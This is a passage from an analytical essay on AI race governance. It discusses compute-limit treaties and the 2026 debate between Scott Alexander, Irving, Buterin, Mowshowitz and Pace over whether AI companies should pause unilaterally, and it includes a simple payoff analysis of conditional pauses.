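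States have no stronger authority to appeal to. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals are unlikely to accept voluntary halts unless they can detect violations and stop them, so a treaty would depend partly on the same threats of sabotage. Sanctions by other countries could help, but a state that had become much richer and more powerful than all of them might ignore those too.

A treaty is therefore safer if it makes the attempt difficult than if it promises to punish the winner. Lifland favors limits on how much computing power developers may use for AI research over rules that block individual models once they reach certain capabilities. A limit on computing power lowers a developer's chance of success from the start. It also gives inspectors something physical to look for, whereas Lifland thinks disputes over whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold are unavoidable. But the limit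 has to tighten if better methods let developers achieve more with the same chips. Other countries must also remain able to catch up or intervene if one of them breaks the limit, because if only one country had enough chips to make the attempt, nobody could enforce the treaty against it.

### Whether to pause first

Laws and treaties take time, and in November 2026 a dispute broke out over what a worried company should do in the meantime. The writer Scott Alexander had published an essay, *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and the essay criticizes the view that companies and countries worried about AI must stop regardless of what their rivals do, with no plan for what happens if the race continues without them.

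According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks it will probably fail, so the companies that take safety seriously also need a fallback, Plan C, which unilateral stopping would ruin. In Plan C, as Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies race ahead to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

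Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked the weakest version of stopping. In the version Irving defends, a leading company stops its capability research and moves the staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause to suit its own organization, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition first. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes.

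That last condition changes the rival's incentives. With the usual payoffs, if a company stops forever, its rival can collect 5 points every round, or 50 in total, not counting the prize. Mutual restraint would bring the rival only 30, so it has no reason to stop. If the company will resume after one round, the rival gets 5 points and then an open race, for a total of 14. Leaving aside its chance of winning the prize during the pause, the rival does better to stop too.

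The developer that pauses takes a risk, though. Suppose two developers are in an open race worth 10 to each, and one pauses for a round, getting 0 instead of 1. If the rival follows, lasting restraint begins. If it doesn't, the race may resume without either side having gained a lead. But the pause may also let the rival win when it otherwise wouldn't have, which leaves the developer that paused with −80.

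| Extra chance that the pause lets the rival win | Chance of being followed that makes the pause worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | The pause is never worthwhile |

Much of the disagreement lies in these two columns. Alexander worries that a pause would let less careful companies win the race. Irving's condition for resuming keeps that danger small by limiting the pause's length. We don't know how likely rivals are to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused or delayed some training since August, but neither offered to continue its pause if rivals joined and end it if they didn't.

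Irving also disputes that promising "we will pause if you do" is easier for a company than pausing. The promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies rarely act on such evidence. This is a good explanation of why conditional promises have produced so little restraint. But Irving's plan has the same problem slightly later, when the company has to judge whether its rivals have followed and whether to resume.

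Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's reply to Buterin at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, and he accepts that attempts to arrange one might fail. But he rejects pressing the better side to surrender once bargaining has failed, which he compares to asking one country to give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace doesn't think the comparison fits, because the careful companies are building the dangerous technology themselves. In one of Pace's alternative analogies, a militia plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterward.

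Alexander's comparison applies better to a permanent stop than to Irving's temporary one, since a country that put its weapons in storage for a month could take them out again. Plan C's more serious weakness is that it postpones cooperation until the companies are closest to the prize, when each needs the most confidence that restraint will last. The careful companies would then have to trust each other after months of trying to get ahead, and their pause could last no longer than their lead over everyone else.

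Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, and that reasonable calls to stop probably help Plan C as well. One reason to agree is that a company risks little by pausing for a month to see whether anyone follows while a rival has almost no chance of winning in that time, but risks far more once a rival might.
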